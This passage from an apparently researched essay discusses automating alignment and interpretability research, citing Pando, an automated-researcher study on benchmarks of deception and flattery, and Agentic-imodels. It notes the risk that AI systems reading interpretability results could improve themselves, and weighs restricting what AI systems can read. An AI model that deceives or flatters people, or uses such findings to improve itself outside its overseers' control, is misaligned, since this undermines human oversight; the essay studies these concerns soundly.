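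In *Pando* (2026), a test bed for interpretability methods, researchers told an AI research agent to improve a second agent, which tries to work out how a model makes decisions that it doesn't explain. The research agent tried 78 variants in about 25.5 hours for roughly $600, or about $8 and 20 minutes each. People kept it running and encouraged it but gave no guidance on methods. Accuracy on the main task was 76.8% for an agent that used a simple gradient method, 80.7% for one that used RelP, an existing method, and 82.7% for the final version. The margins of error overlap, so the last gain may be noise. Much of the improvement seems to have come from adopting an existing technique, which is the kind of exploitation people worry about. However, the agent used it to improve interpretability, and an agent could also speed up safety research this way.

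Some researchers expect automation to favour capabilities anyway. Lermen argues that automated researchers can optimise directly for capability gains because these are easier to score and verify, while nobody has a good score for honesty or for not seeking power. He counts interpretability as alignment research, though he notes that it has some benchmarks. In the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, one commenter added that people can judge capabilities progress by simple measures such as revenue and can try again after a failure, whereas judging alignment depends on fallible human opinion and a serious failure might be permanent.

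Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful about alignment research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. He would automate that part first and use the results to help with the rest. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, provide evidence that the first step can work. They gave AI agents ten problems that already have benchmarks, including deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and then tried to improve its score. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Interpretability work that can be scored, such as detecting a known kind of misbehaviour, should benefit in the same way, but explaining a whole network is much harder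 to score.

The same experiment bears on whether automation makes published insights less necessary. Giving the agents human ideas as a starting point did not improve the results, which suggests that many inexpensive experiments can replace some human insight. But the human ideas came from a few hours' work, and the agents could read the published literature, so the experiment doesn't show that the agents could do without years of earlier research.

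Quick experiments also work only for questions that can be tested on small models. If a tweak lowers the loss in a half-hour run, agents will probably find it without any theory of circuits, so keeping it secret gains little. A change that helps only in a very large model is different, because each test takes an enormous amount of computing power however cheap the labour is. Engineers working at that scale still have a reason to want understanding that helps them choose which few designs to try. If automation makes any kind of interpretability finding more sensitive, it is probably this kind, and Hobbhahn and Chan already placed such foundational insights at the most private level.

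AI systems are also starting to read interpretability results. Mckernon and Shovelain warned in 2023 that making AI understandable to AI is much riskier than making it understandable to people, since a system that understands itself can improve itself more easily. *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested a mild version of this, using an automated loop to design small statistical models whose written descriptions a language model could follow well enough to answer questions about their behaviour. Giving these models to AI agents raised the agents' scores on a data-analysis benchmark by up to 73%. The research did not involve circuits, and the agents were reading simple tools rather than themselves, but it shows that explanations written for AI systems can make those systems more capable.

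This makes secrecy a weaker safeguard inside companies that build AI. A finding that never leaves Anthropic could still reach the AI agents that do its capabilities research. To keep the promise Soares asks for, a company would have to restrict what its AI systems can read as well as what its staff can publish.
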